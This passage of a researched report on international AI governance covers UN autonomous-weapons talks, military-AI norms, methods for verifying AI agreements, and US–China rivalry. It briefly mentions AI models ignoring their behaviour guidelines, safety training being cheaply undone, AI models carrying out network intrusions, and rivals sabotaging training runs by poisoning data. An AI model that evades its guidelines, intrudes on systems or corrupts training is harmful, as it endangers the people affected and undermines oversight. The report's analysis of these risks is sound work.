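States have also argued over the verb "identify". India, Japan and Singapore want the description of autonomous weapons to cover only those that identify possible targets, select one and engage it. They worry that a looser description would cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra verb could make the rules too narrow. If an officer marked ten vehicles on a screen as hostile and a drone decided which of them to hit, the extra verb could let the drone's owner argue that it was not an autonomous weapon because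 a person had identified the targets.

Bruun and colleagues conclude that these seemingly technical arguments come from states' interests in how broad the rules should be. Diplomats also find it easier to defend a choice of wording than to announce that their government wants to keep a particular weapon.

### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly needs only a majority to pass a resolution, so supporters of new rules have brought the subject there every year since 2023. The figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), Bruun and colleagues, and The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The 2026 vote was in the Assembly's disarmament committee, and the others were in the full Assembly.

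| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution mainly sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report from the secretary-general |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the Geneva text, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiation of rules |

Support barely changed after 2024 even though the later resolutions called for more, which suggests that most of these states are sincere. Opposition changed more, as the United States voted for the 2024 resolution but against the next two. Bruun and colleagues attribute this partly to the new administration in Washington and partly to worsening international tensions. The only other states to vote against in 2026 were Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

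China abstained in 2025 and 2026. It favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls carefully cultivated ambiguity. This position lets China side with the majority in principle while other countries block the instrument.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

The parties to the convention met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' report. Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating a set of rules. In October the United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. On the first day Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil-society groups.

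*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so the account is partisan, but it is unusually detailed. At first, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every important part of the text had rival wordings. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though hardly anyone seemed to know what the term meant. It later became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

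In the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states were to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Løvold's claim that Russia and the United States got what they wanted seems too strong, since the American plan would have taken five years and excluded binding rules from the start. But the experts must still work by consensus, so either country can refuse a protocol in 2028 as easily as it did in 2026.

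The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision to extend the talks a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it pessimistically (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

### Norms for the rest of military AI

Armed forces also use AI to sort intelligence, suggest targets, detect threats and organise supplies, and the Geneva experts' mandate does not cover these uses.

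In 2023 the United States published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an early attempt to set norms for military AI. The declaration recommends legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, testing, training for operators, and a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. More than 50 states endorsed it, though Russia and China did not. American forces already had policies on most of these points, so the declaration called for less change from the United States than from other countries. The United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*.

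The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits to bring companies and researchers into the discussion alongside governments. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number supported the more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Only about 35 states endorsed the final text in A Coruña in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Kenya will host a fourth summit in April 2027. The organisers have not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia describes the process as destructive.

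In December 2024, UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, asked the secretary-general to collect states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 governments replied, compared with 73 in the similar exercise on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues think this shows that states have less developed positions on the wider subject. A year later, the Assembly voted 167 to 5 for resolution 80/58, which arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva.

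Most of the states at those exchanges, on 15–17 June 2026, wanted a new UN process, and many saw a working group open to any member as the obvious choice. The United States did not attend, having argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN is a gross violation of national sovereignty. Russia attended and said it could accept a dialogue run by consensus, which would give it a veto. China supported a new process and criticised the United States for weak oversight of its AI companies.

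On 30 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution that provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The resolution received 171 votes in favour, according to Nguyen's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The term "structured dialogue" suggests something looser than a working group.

Nearly five times as many states supported this dialogue as endorsed the A Coruña text. Endorsing a summit text is a larger commitment than voting for a dialogue, which obliges a government to do little more than send a diplomat. A government that endorses a text is stating how its own forces ought to behave, and critics can later quote that statement against it.

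Governments also engage with military AI to some extent in settings where they make no concessions. UNIDIR's new centre on military AI has received money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October the centre began work on voluntary guidelines for companies that design military AI, whose choices strongly affect whether a system is predictable.

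### The resolution on nuclear command

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that AI in these systems will not initiate a decision to use the weapons on its own.

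The UN resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. No nuclear-weapon state supported it (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). Yet the resolution cites statements by the United States, China, Britain and France in favour of human control.

One likely reason is again scope. The American and Chinese statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution covers the whole system around that decision, including the communications and software that feed into it. Governments may want to add AI to these without explaining each step to the UN. Nuclear-armed states also tend to resist texts that call for eliminating their weapons, as this one does.

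The first version of the American declaration on military AI, in February 2023, called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed that November left this out.

Human control over nuclear launches looks closest to acceptance of all the norms on military AI, though it may require little of states beyond what they already do. Meeting the resolution's request for published policies would require more of them, since outsiders could then compare a state's equipment and exercises with its stated rules.

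### Do these norms restrain anyone?

Supporters of non-binding norms argue that they work slowly and indirectly. Governments can agree on them faster than on a treaty, and states that would never sign one can still take part. Military lawyers then borrow the wording for their own rules, allies come to expect it of one another, and a state that ignores it stands out. The ban on anti-personnel mines partly supports this. The United States never joined the treaty, so the ban was only a norm for it, yet American forces hardly used such mines for more than two decades after 1997.

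Critics think such norms let governments look responsible without changing their behaviour. A state can attend every meeting while its forces keep buying the weapons under discussion, and by the time the talks end those forces may depend on them. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, complained in November 2026 that states had agreed only to keep talking for a 14th year while these weapons enable atrocities.

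In 2012, before the Geneva talks began, the Pentagon issued a directive requiring autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is close to the phrase from Geneva, but it is weak evidence for the supporters' case. If one text influenced the other, the American rule probably shaped the international wording.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that told the armed forces to become "AI-first". It treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned systems, and it ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". It did not repeal the 2012 directive or order anyone to remove people from decisions to fire. But the contract rule prevents suppliers from holding the armed forces to limits that the law does not impose, including non-binding norms. This closes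 off one way such norms could influence conduct, through the companies that build the systems.

Within about a year the United States also changed its votes at the UN, declined to endorse the A Coruña text and stayed away from the June exchanges. Such a broad, rapid reversal after a change of government suggests that officials had not stopped debating these norms. The language still has some influence, though. After the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration itself presented human involvement in military decisions as something worth agreeing on with China.

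On the battlefield there is even less sign of restraint. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) calls autonomous weapons a battlefield reality in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to the Los Angeles Times. Unreliable software and commanders' reluctance to trust it, which are unrelated to diplomacy in Geneva, explain the slow spread at least as well as a norm does.

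The evidence that violators feel isolated is mixed. The week before the November conference, North Korea boasted of a torpedo system that uses AI, which suggests it did not fear disapproval. But North Korea is an extreme case, since it has little reputation to lose.

Campaigners suspected that Russia tried to keep observers out of the conference to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. If so, Russia cares about the norm. But Excélsior reports that Russia wanted to stop the European Union from denouncing the war itself, which would mean the dispute had little to do with AI.

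A binding treaty would not remove the problem. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, had followed the mine treaty for years but withdrew in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared an attack and thought the rule had become too dangerous to keep. But the treaty required six months' notice, so other states could see the change coming. The United States had no such obligation when it stopped work on its declaration.

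The treaty's supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as happened with the mine ban, so that no single country has a veto. They might get strict rules quickly, but the states that most need restraining would probably stay out. For those states the treaty would be another non-binding norm, though perhaps a stronger one than a text they had helped to weaken.

So far the critics have the stronger case on the United States and Russia. The states that endorsed the A Coruña text are harder to judge, because outsiders can seldom tell whether a drone selected its own target or an officer approved the strike.

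## How can states check one another's promises about AI?

States can check a promise about AI most easily when breaking it would require something large and physical, such as a data centre full of specialised chips. Promises about a weapon's software are much harder to check, and inspectors cannot check how a government will use a power it does not yet have. Even where a check would work, a state may refuse it because the inspectors would learn too much.

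### Why inspections can prevent an agreement

Armed forces took about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016, and many rivals would be better off if both sides spent less. The obvious reason why they rarely agree to do so is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this explanation incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. The trouble is that inspectors who can find a hidden weapon can also find targets and weaknesses. A deal that relies on inspections is therefore possible only if

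openness needed to deter cheating ≤ openness the inspected state can safely allow

Openness here means the chance that inspections would reveal cheating. Suppose a state would gain 30 by cheating unnoticed and lose 20 if caught. It has no reason to cheat if openness is at least 60%. But inspections also help the inspecting state plan an attack. Suppose that state gets 50 from the deal, while attacking would be worth 30 to it without inspections, plus 4 for every ten percentage points of openness. Attacking is then worth more than the deal if openness is above 50%. The two states cannot make the deal, because the 60% openness needed to deter cheating would make attacking worthwhile.

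Either of two changes would solve this problem. If inspectors could do the same job while learning half as much, attacking would never be worth more than the deal. If satellites and spies could already catch 60% of cheating, the states would not need inspections.

Coe and Vaynman find both solutions in the historical record. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit air forces, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to bombers. Checking those factories and stocks would have required inspectors. Britain, where one minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", refused them because they would have exposed how poorly it was armed.

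In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it could not accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded with narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

Iraq shows what can happen when neither solution is available. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

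These cases make the trade-off credible, but they do not show how often it is the main obstacle. Officials can also use the need for secrecy as an excuse to resist inspections. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their generals were doing this mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

### A cap on large training runs

A cap on training would limit the number of computing operations used to produce an AI model. States cannot simply ban the chips needed for training, because hospitals, banks and laboratories use them too. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit military competition without losing valuable civilian uses.

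A rival state can recognise large data centres from outside by their buildings, cooling equipment and power supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find those that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But a data centre too small to be reliably detected may still be able to break a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 1,000 of them could reach that limit in about a month, using about 1 megawatt.

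Sales records can help states track AI chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but could place only 15% of the total in specific buildings. New chips are easier to follow, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that states could track new chips and control those in monitored buildings, where inspectors could cut the power as a last resort. Chips that a state has already hidden are harder to control. As training methods improve, a dangerous model requires fewer chips, so a hidden site can be smaller and harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether these measures are technically feasible, not whether governments would accept them.

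Once a state has declared a data centre, other states need to check what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that record data passing between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors can, for instance, compare power readings with the work declared. If a data centre used enough electricity for 100 units of work and its owner declares only 80, the owner has to explain the other 20. Inspectors can also rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the declared result.

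Such records could reveal valuable secrets, so Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a procedure that keeps them private:

1. While the chips work, trusted hardware turns the data into a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, and sends it to the other state. The code does not reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different code.
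2. Later, the inspected state brings the original data to a neutral data centre that both states guard, perhaps in a third country.
3. Computers there recalculate the code. If it matches, the data are the same as before.
4. The other state's tests run on the data, and only the result leaves the building.

The inspecting state can keep its tests secret too, so that the other state cannot train a model just to pass them. Like the 1987 missile sensor, this procedure reveals little beyond what the states agreed to check. But it covers only monitored chips, so states would still have to look for hidden ones.

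Parts of this system exist. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, who inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data without revealing the data. The demonstration relied on a family of techniques that includes confidential computing, a security feature of recent Nvidia chips. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

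| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large data centres; some hidden activity | In use |
| On-site inspection | Whether chips and equipment match a declaration | Usable now, but needs many inspectors |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites; false records | Usable now; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
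| Confidential computing | That an agreed program ran on particular data | On sale and demonstrated; not secure enough against great powers |
| Network recorders and power sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the activity | Proposed; needs research and testing |
| Neutral data centre | Whether secret data comply with a rule | Proposed; security problems remain unsolved |
| New controls inside chips | What each chip may do | Proposed; several years away |

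The verification methods that states could use now are mostly the oldest ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but notes that it cannot provide continuous monitoring. Newer work is still at the design stage. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would record all traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world.

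Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a fuller system would take one to three years of intense effort. They give no firm cost for the network-based version. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that states will be able to evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. The shorter estimates are best read as what governments could achieve if they gave the work high priority and met no serious unexpected problems.

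A training cap could meet Coe and Vaynman's condition if most of the chips are in commercial data centres that hold few military secrets. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments not to build AI data centres next to advanced weapons. The condition is harder to meet when armed forces run the chips, or when the cap is so low that inspectors would have to search ordinary buildings across the country.

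### Human approval in an autonomous weapon

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a person approved a strike, so a state might invite inspectors to examine a drone and confirm that its software is not connected to the trigger. The inspectors would have to check every drone of that type, and they would learn details that could help an enemy defeat it. The owner could also get around the inspection by having a computer elsewhere send the firing signal. Harack and colleagues note that this would still limit the drone, because it would have to stay in contact with the computer and an enemy could jam the link.

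Checking the software is harder still. A state could show inspectors a program that always waits for approval, then replace it after they leave. Special hardware might prove which program a drone is carrying, even from its wreckage, but Harack and colleagues consider this speculative. They rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" degree today and to a "limited" degree after five years of serious effort.

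Records kept by the weapon are the most practical option. The drone, or its control station, could log each target, the information the operator saw and the moment of approval. It could send a commitment code immediately, and the state could reveal the log to a neutral reviewer years later, when its secrets mattered less. This uses existing technology, although long missions might produce more data than a drone can store. A delayed review could deter some violations, but it could not calm an immediate crisis. A log that records an officer pressing a button also may not show whether the officer had time to think.

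Checking this promise requires more openness than armed forces can safely allow, because a state can change software quickly and secretly, but almost any detail of a weapon might help an enemy. Unless private checks on logs become much more trustworthy, the promise does not meet Coe and Vaynman's condition.

### No AI authority to launch nuclear weapons

To confirm that no AI system can order a nuclear launch, inspectors would need to trace every route by which an order could reach a missile. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show who or what gives the order. A rival that knew the routes would know where to cut them, so a nuclear state could safely allow almost no openness.

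Even when states can do almost no checking, a deal is still possible if it needs almost none. How much it needs depends on how tempting it is to cheat. A government that wants to decide for itself whether to retaliate gains nothing by secretly handing that decision to a machine, so its promise can hold with almost no checking. The danger is a government that wants automatic retaliation badly enough to install it in secret, because its rivals would have little chance of proving that it had.

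States can gather some indirect evidence. Spies and defectors may learn how launch officers train, and rivals can watch for crews on nuclear-armed aircraft. Nuclear states also fit some weapons with electronic locks that prevent firing without authorisation. Patell and Guest cite these locks as a sign that states can credibly lock a weapon, but the locks restrain individual officers, not the armed forces as a whole.

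### When is it true that software cannot be verified?

The objection is correct for any promise that a state could break with a secret copy of a program on ordinary computers. Harack and colleagues think robust agreements against making cyber weapons are infeasible because states can develop and store the weapons unseen. The objection is also largely correct for weapons whose owners can change the software after an inspection.

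States can check some promises about AI software. When the software needs scarce hardware, as large training runs do, inspectors can watch the hardware. States can also check many claims about a particular program. For example, if two states agree to test new models for their ability to help make biological weapons, commitment codes can show that the model a company released is the one that was tested. The codes cannot show that the test was good or that the model performed to its full ability. It is therefore easier for a state to verify that a rival tested a model than to verify that the model is safe.

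Technical progress can also change whether states can check a promise. If they can check a cap on training while dangerous models need 10,000 chips, they may no longer be able to when 100 are enough.

### Promises about the future

Patell and Guest want the United States to be able to promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. That promise concerns a future decision. One way to make it believable is a costly signal, an action whose cost reveals what a state intends or changes what it would gain by breaking its word. Patell and Guest assess four kinds of costly signal.

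| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Does it make restraint credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI follow rules | Hardly, since an aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that work | Hardly, for the same reason |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public vow that would damage its reputation if broken | Only if the damage outweighs the gain |
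| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds | Only if the assets are worth more than the gain |

Suppose an aggressive government expects to gain 100 by dominating its rivals. If it gives up 20 in advance to look peaceful, it still gains 100 by attacking later, so the sacrifice doesn't prove that it is peaceful. If it would instead lose 20 for breaking a public promise, attacking still leaves it 80 better off. The penalty has to reach 100 before restraint becomes the better choice. A country with overwhelming power might also care much less about its reputation, so a penalty that looks large today could shrink by the time it is needed.

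Intentions can also change, as they did when the United States retreated from its own declaration on military AI. Leaders may become more ambitious once domination becomes possible.

For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. The United States could hold regular talks, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes. It could also require congressional consultation before a first strike. The wording would matter, because one earlier bill covered only operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might not meet either condition.

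Another suggestion is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Models do not always follow these documents, and anyone with full access to a model can cheaply undo much of its training to refuse harmful requests.

The more speculative measures would bind the United States more tightly. It could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, or systems that disable important American assets if the United States strikes first. These would have to recognise an attack reliably, and both sides would have reasons to fool them. A weapon that stops working outside a set area is simpler because it only has to detect its own location. The rival would still need proof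 that the United States had no weapons without such limits.

Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance would be very difficult if rivals were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it against them. Reassurance becomes more feasible if rivals doubt either point. Patell and Guest do not claim that restraint is the best strategy, and some of their measures could backfire. New rules for AI-derived weapons, for instance, might convince a rival that such weapons were close.

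Their argument is mostly theoretical, but it suggests that governments should start early. Modest measures can work while a rival has doubts about American power, but those doubts will fade if the American lead becomes large and obvious.

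## Why do rival states hold back from cooperation on AI?

Rival states hold back from cooperation on AI mainly because the state that is ahead fears losing its lead and the one behind fears never catching up. Chip restrictions, accusations of theft and domestic politics add to distrust. Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of agreements, but that threat works only if rivals know what would provoke sabotage and can talk when something goes wrong.

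### The leader's argument

As Xi's visit to Washington ended in September 2026, Trump told reporters that the United States led China in AI by at least a year, and that China therefore wanted "to stop our progress." "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, had already called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He told CNBC on 20 November, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026).

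A limit on AI development requires the state that is ahead to give up progress that its rival could not have made yet. If the rival then cheats, that state may lose its lead for good.

A leading state can accept many useful agreements without giving up its lead. Bessent himself said in the CNBC interview that requiring human involvement in major military operations had nothing to do with competition. Similarly, warning a rival about a stray AI agent doesn't improve the rival's models. Even when an agreement would limit development, the leader has a reason to negotiate early, because it will have less to offer if its lead shrinks.

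### The follower's argument

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Two days later China's foreign ministry answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). According to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" at about the same time, so both governments rejected the idea almost immediately.

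China's suspicion had some basis, because Amodei also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies copying American models. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites the Chinese telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who thinks American companies want their rivals to slow down because their own lead is getting harder to keep. The view has lasted. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government adviser Gao Wen said "development is paramount" at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December.

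Chinese officials acknowledge AI's dangers. In September the minister of state security published an essay listing six main risks from AI, including a threat to China's political system, and a new Chinese safety framework warns that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (Mint; Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). China could therefore accept some limits, provided they did not keep it permanently behind the United States.

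An agreement to limit AI development is difficult to arrange. If American companies are a year ahead, China would object to a freeze because it would stay a year behind for as long as the freeze lasted. The United States would object to letting everyone advance to the same ceiling, since China would then catch up. A compromise might combine a freeze with compensation, such as access to chips or to medical discoveries made with AI, but the two governments would first have to agree on the size of the gap. Trump puts it at a year or more, while Qi cites a Stanford report that found a difference of only 2.7% in the performance of the two countries' best models.

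### When a rival gains more

Both arguments depend on relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with its rival. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states may refuse a deal that benefits them if it benefits a rival more, because today's partner could become tomorrow's enemy. He expressed this in a simple formula:

value of a deal = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain)

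Here k measures how much the state worries about falling behind. Suppose a deal gives state A a gain of 3 and state B a gain of 5, a gap of 2. If k is 2, the deal is worth 3 − (2 × 2) = −1 to A, so A refuses it even though both states would gain.

If the same deal also prevents an AI accident in which each state would have lost 10, the gains become 13 and 15, and the deal is worth 13 − 2 × 2 = 9 to A. The gap is still 2, but it now matters much less than the loss both states avoid. A would refuse only if k were above 6.5.

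Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that concern about relative gains blocks cooperation much less often than Grieco's argument suggests. The concern is most damaging when only two states are involved and they care about little besides relative gains. With more states, falling behind one partner matters less, because a state can gain on others at the same time. In AI, the presence of other states does little to ease the concern, since the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else.

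Robert Powell argued in the same year that states care about relative gains because a rival might turn its gains into military force. When war would be too destructive for either side to contemplate, that fear fades and cooperation becomes easier. Nuclear weapons should have this effect on the United States and China, unless AI could one day find a rival's submarines or shoot down its missiles. Very powerful AI would thus increase the loss that both states want to avoid, but also give each more reason to fear the other's gains.

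Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply the idea of a shared loss to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind (middle column below). The last column adds an illustrative shared loss of 2 if one state races and 3 if both do.

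| What the states do | A's payoff without a shared danger | A's payoff with a shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 2 |
| Only B races | 0 | −2 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 |

Without the shared danger, state A does better by racing, whatever state B does. The danger changes this, so that A does better by racing only if B races too. Each state then needs to trust that the other will hold back, and information and verification can help build that trust. If the harm to each state from a race by both were 5 instead of 3, A would do better to hold back even if B raced.

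Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because each state's conduct influences the other's. The shared dangers they list include losing control of AI and a preventive war by a frightened rival. The argument works only on leaders who believe in these dangers.

### Chips, copying and spying

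Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded by renting time on these chips in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of them (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this.

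Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that data centres must also find out who ultimately owns their customers, and that a centre that later starts serving a Chinese company may need permission for chips it already has.

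China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new US chip rule, which it said contradicted understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The US Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent, who asks China to trust the incident channel, runs the Treasury and so also helped to cut off China's access to chips. Xi still hosted Trump two days after the ministry's threat, which suggests the dispute had not made talks impossible.

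Supporters of chip controls can argue that a larger American lead makes the race safer, as it does in some of the models described earlier. But a country that is behind may respond by taking more risks or by making its own chips. If Chinese factories eventually replaced the few foreign companies that now make nearly all advanced chips, other countries would find it harder to track chips and verify a limit on training.

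The two countries also quarrel over distillation, the training of one model on the answers of another. Bessent told Congress in September that this was "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. A company that fears copying has a reason to reveal less about its models, including details that would help others investigate an accident.

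Suspicions of spying have reached the chip industry too. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor security risks in its H20 chips, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. Such suspicions could make it harder for the two states to agree on using chips to verify compliance with an AI agreement, since each might fear that the other would use the same features for spying.

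Cyberattacks cause distrust partly because people blame the country that made the AI model used. In the November interview Bessent said that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". This is not true in general, since OpenAI's models carried out the intrusions at Hugging Face and the Australian health portal. Many leading Chinese models are also free to download, so an attacker in any country can use them. If someone attacked an American hospital with a Chinese model, that alone would be almost no evidence that the Chinese government was involved.

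### Obstacles at home

Companies lobby governments in different directions. Huang wanted to sell more chips to China, while Amodei wants stricter controls. According to Frudd, Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Companies may therefore resist an agreement that requires them to delay a model or show it to inspectors. They are easier to persuade when a rule also protects them. For example, if every company had to report incidents, honest companies might not look more dangerous than secretive ones.

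Government departments disagree as well. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written a Commerce Department rule pointed to a split within the administration. The law firm notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls. The department now maintains that renting it to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Chen Hong, a Chinese academic quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, attributes the new rule to domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. If Chinese officials share this view, they will wonder whether an American negotiator can deliver what he promises.

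States may also doubt that a rival's promise will survive a change of government. The Biden administration published a worldwide system of chip controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally abolished it in the November rule. Governments can make a promise last longer by writing it into domestic law or by choosing arrangements that their own armed forces and agencies want to keep. The American navy, for example, kept meeting with the Soviet and then the Russian navy under presidents of both parties.

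Secrecy can be the hardest domestic obstacle, because officials may be unable to admit an accident without exposing a hidden programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, since the truth would have revealed a biological weapons programme banned by treaty. Russia's president did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992. An official whose secret AI agent had entered a foreign network would have a similar reason to lie. A narrow form of notice could help if officials had to disclose only when the activity began, whether anyone had ordered it and how to stop it, although even that would confirm that the agent existed.

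### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Given these obstacles to cooperation, states might instead restrain one another by threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the best-known case for this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state tries to build AI far more capable than people, other states have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. The state could dominate everyone else if it controls the AI, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. The researchers think rivals also have the means to stop the project. Spies could recruit an employee to corrupt the training data, or hackers could quietly spoil a training run. More openly, rivals could attack a data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, use missiles.

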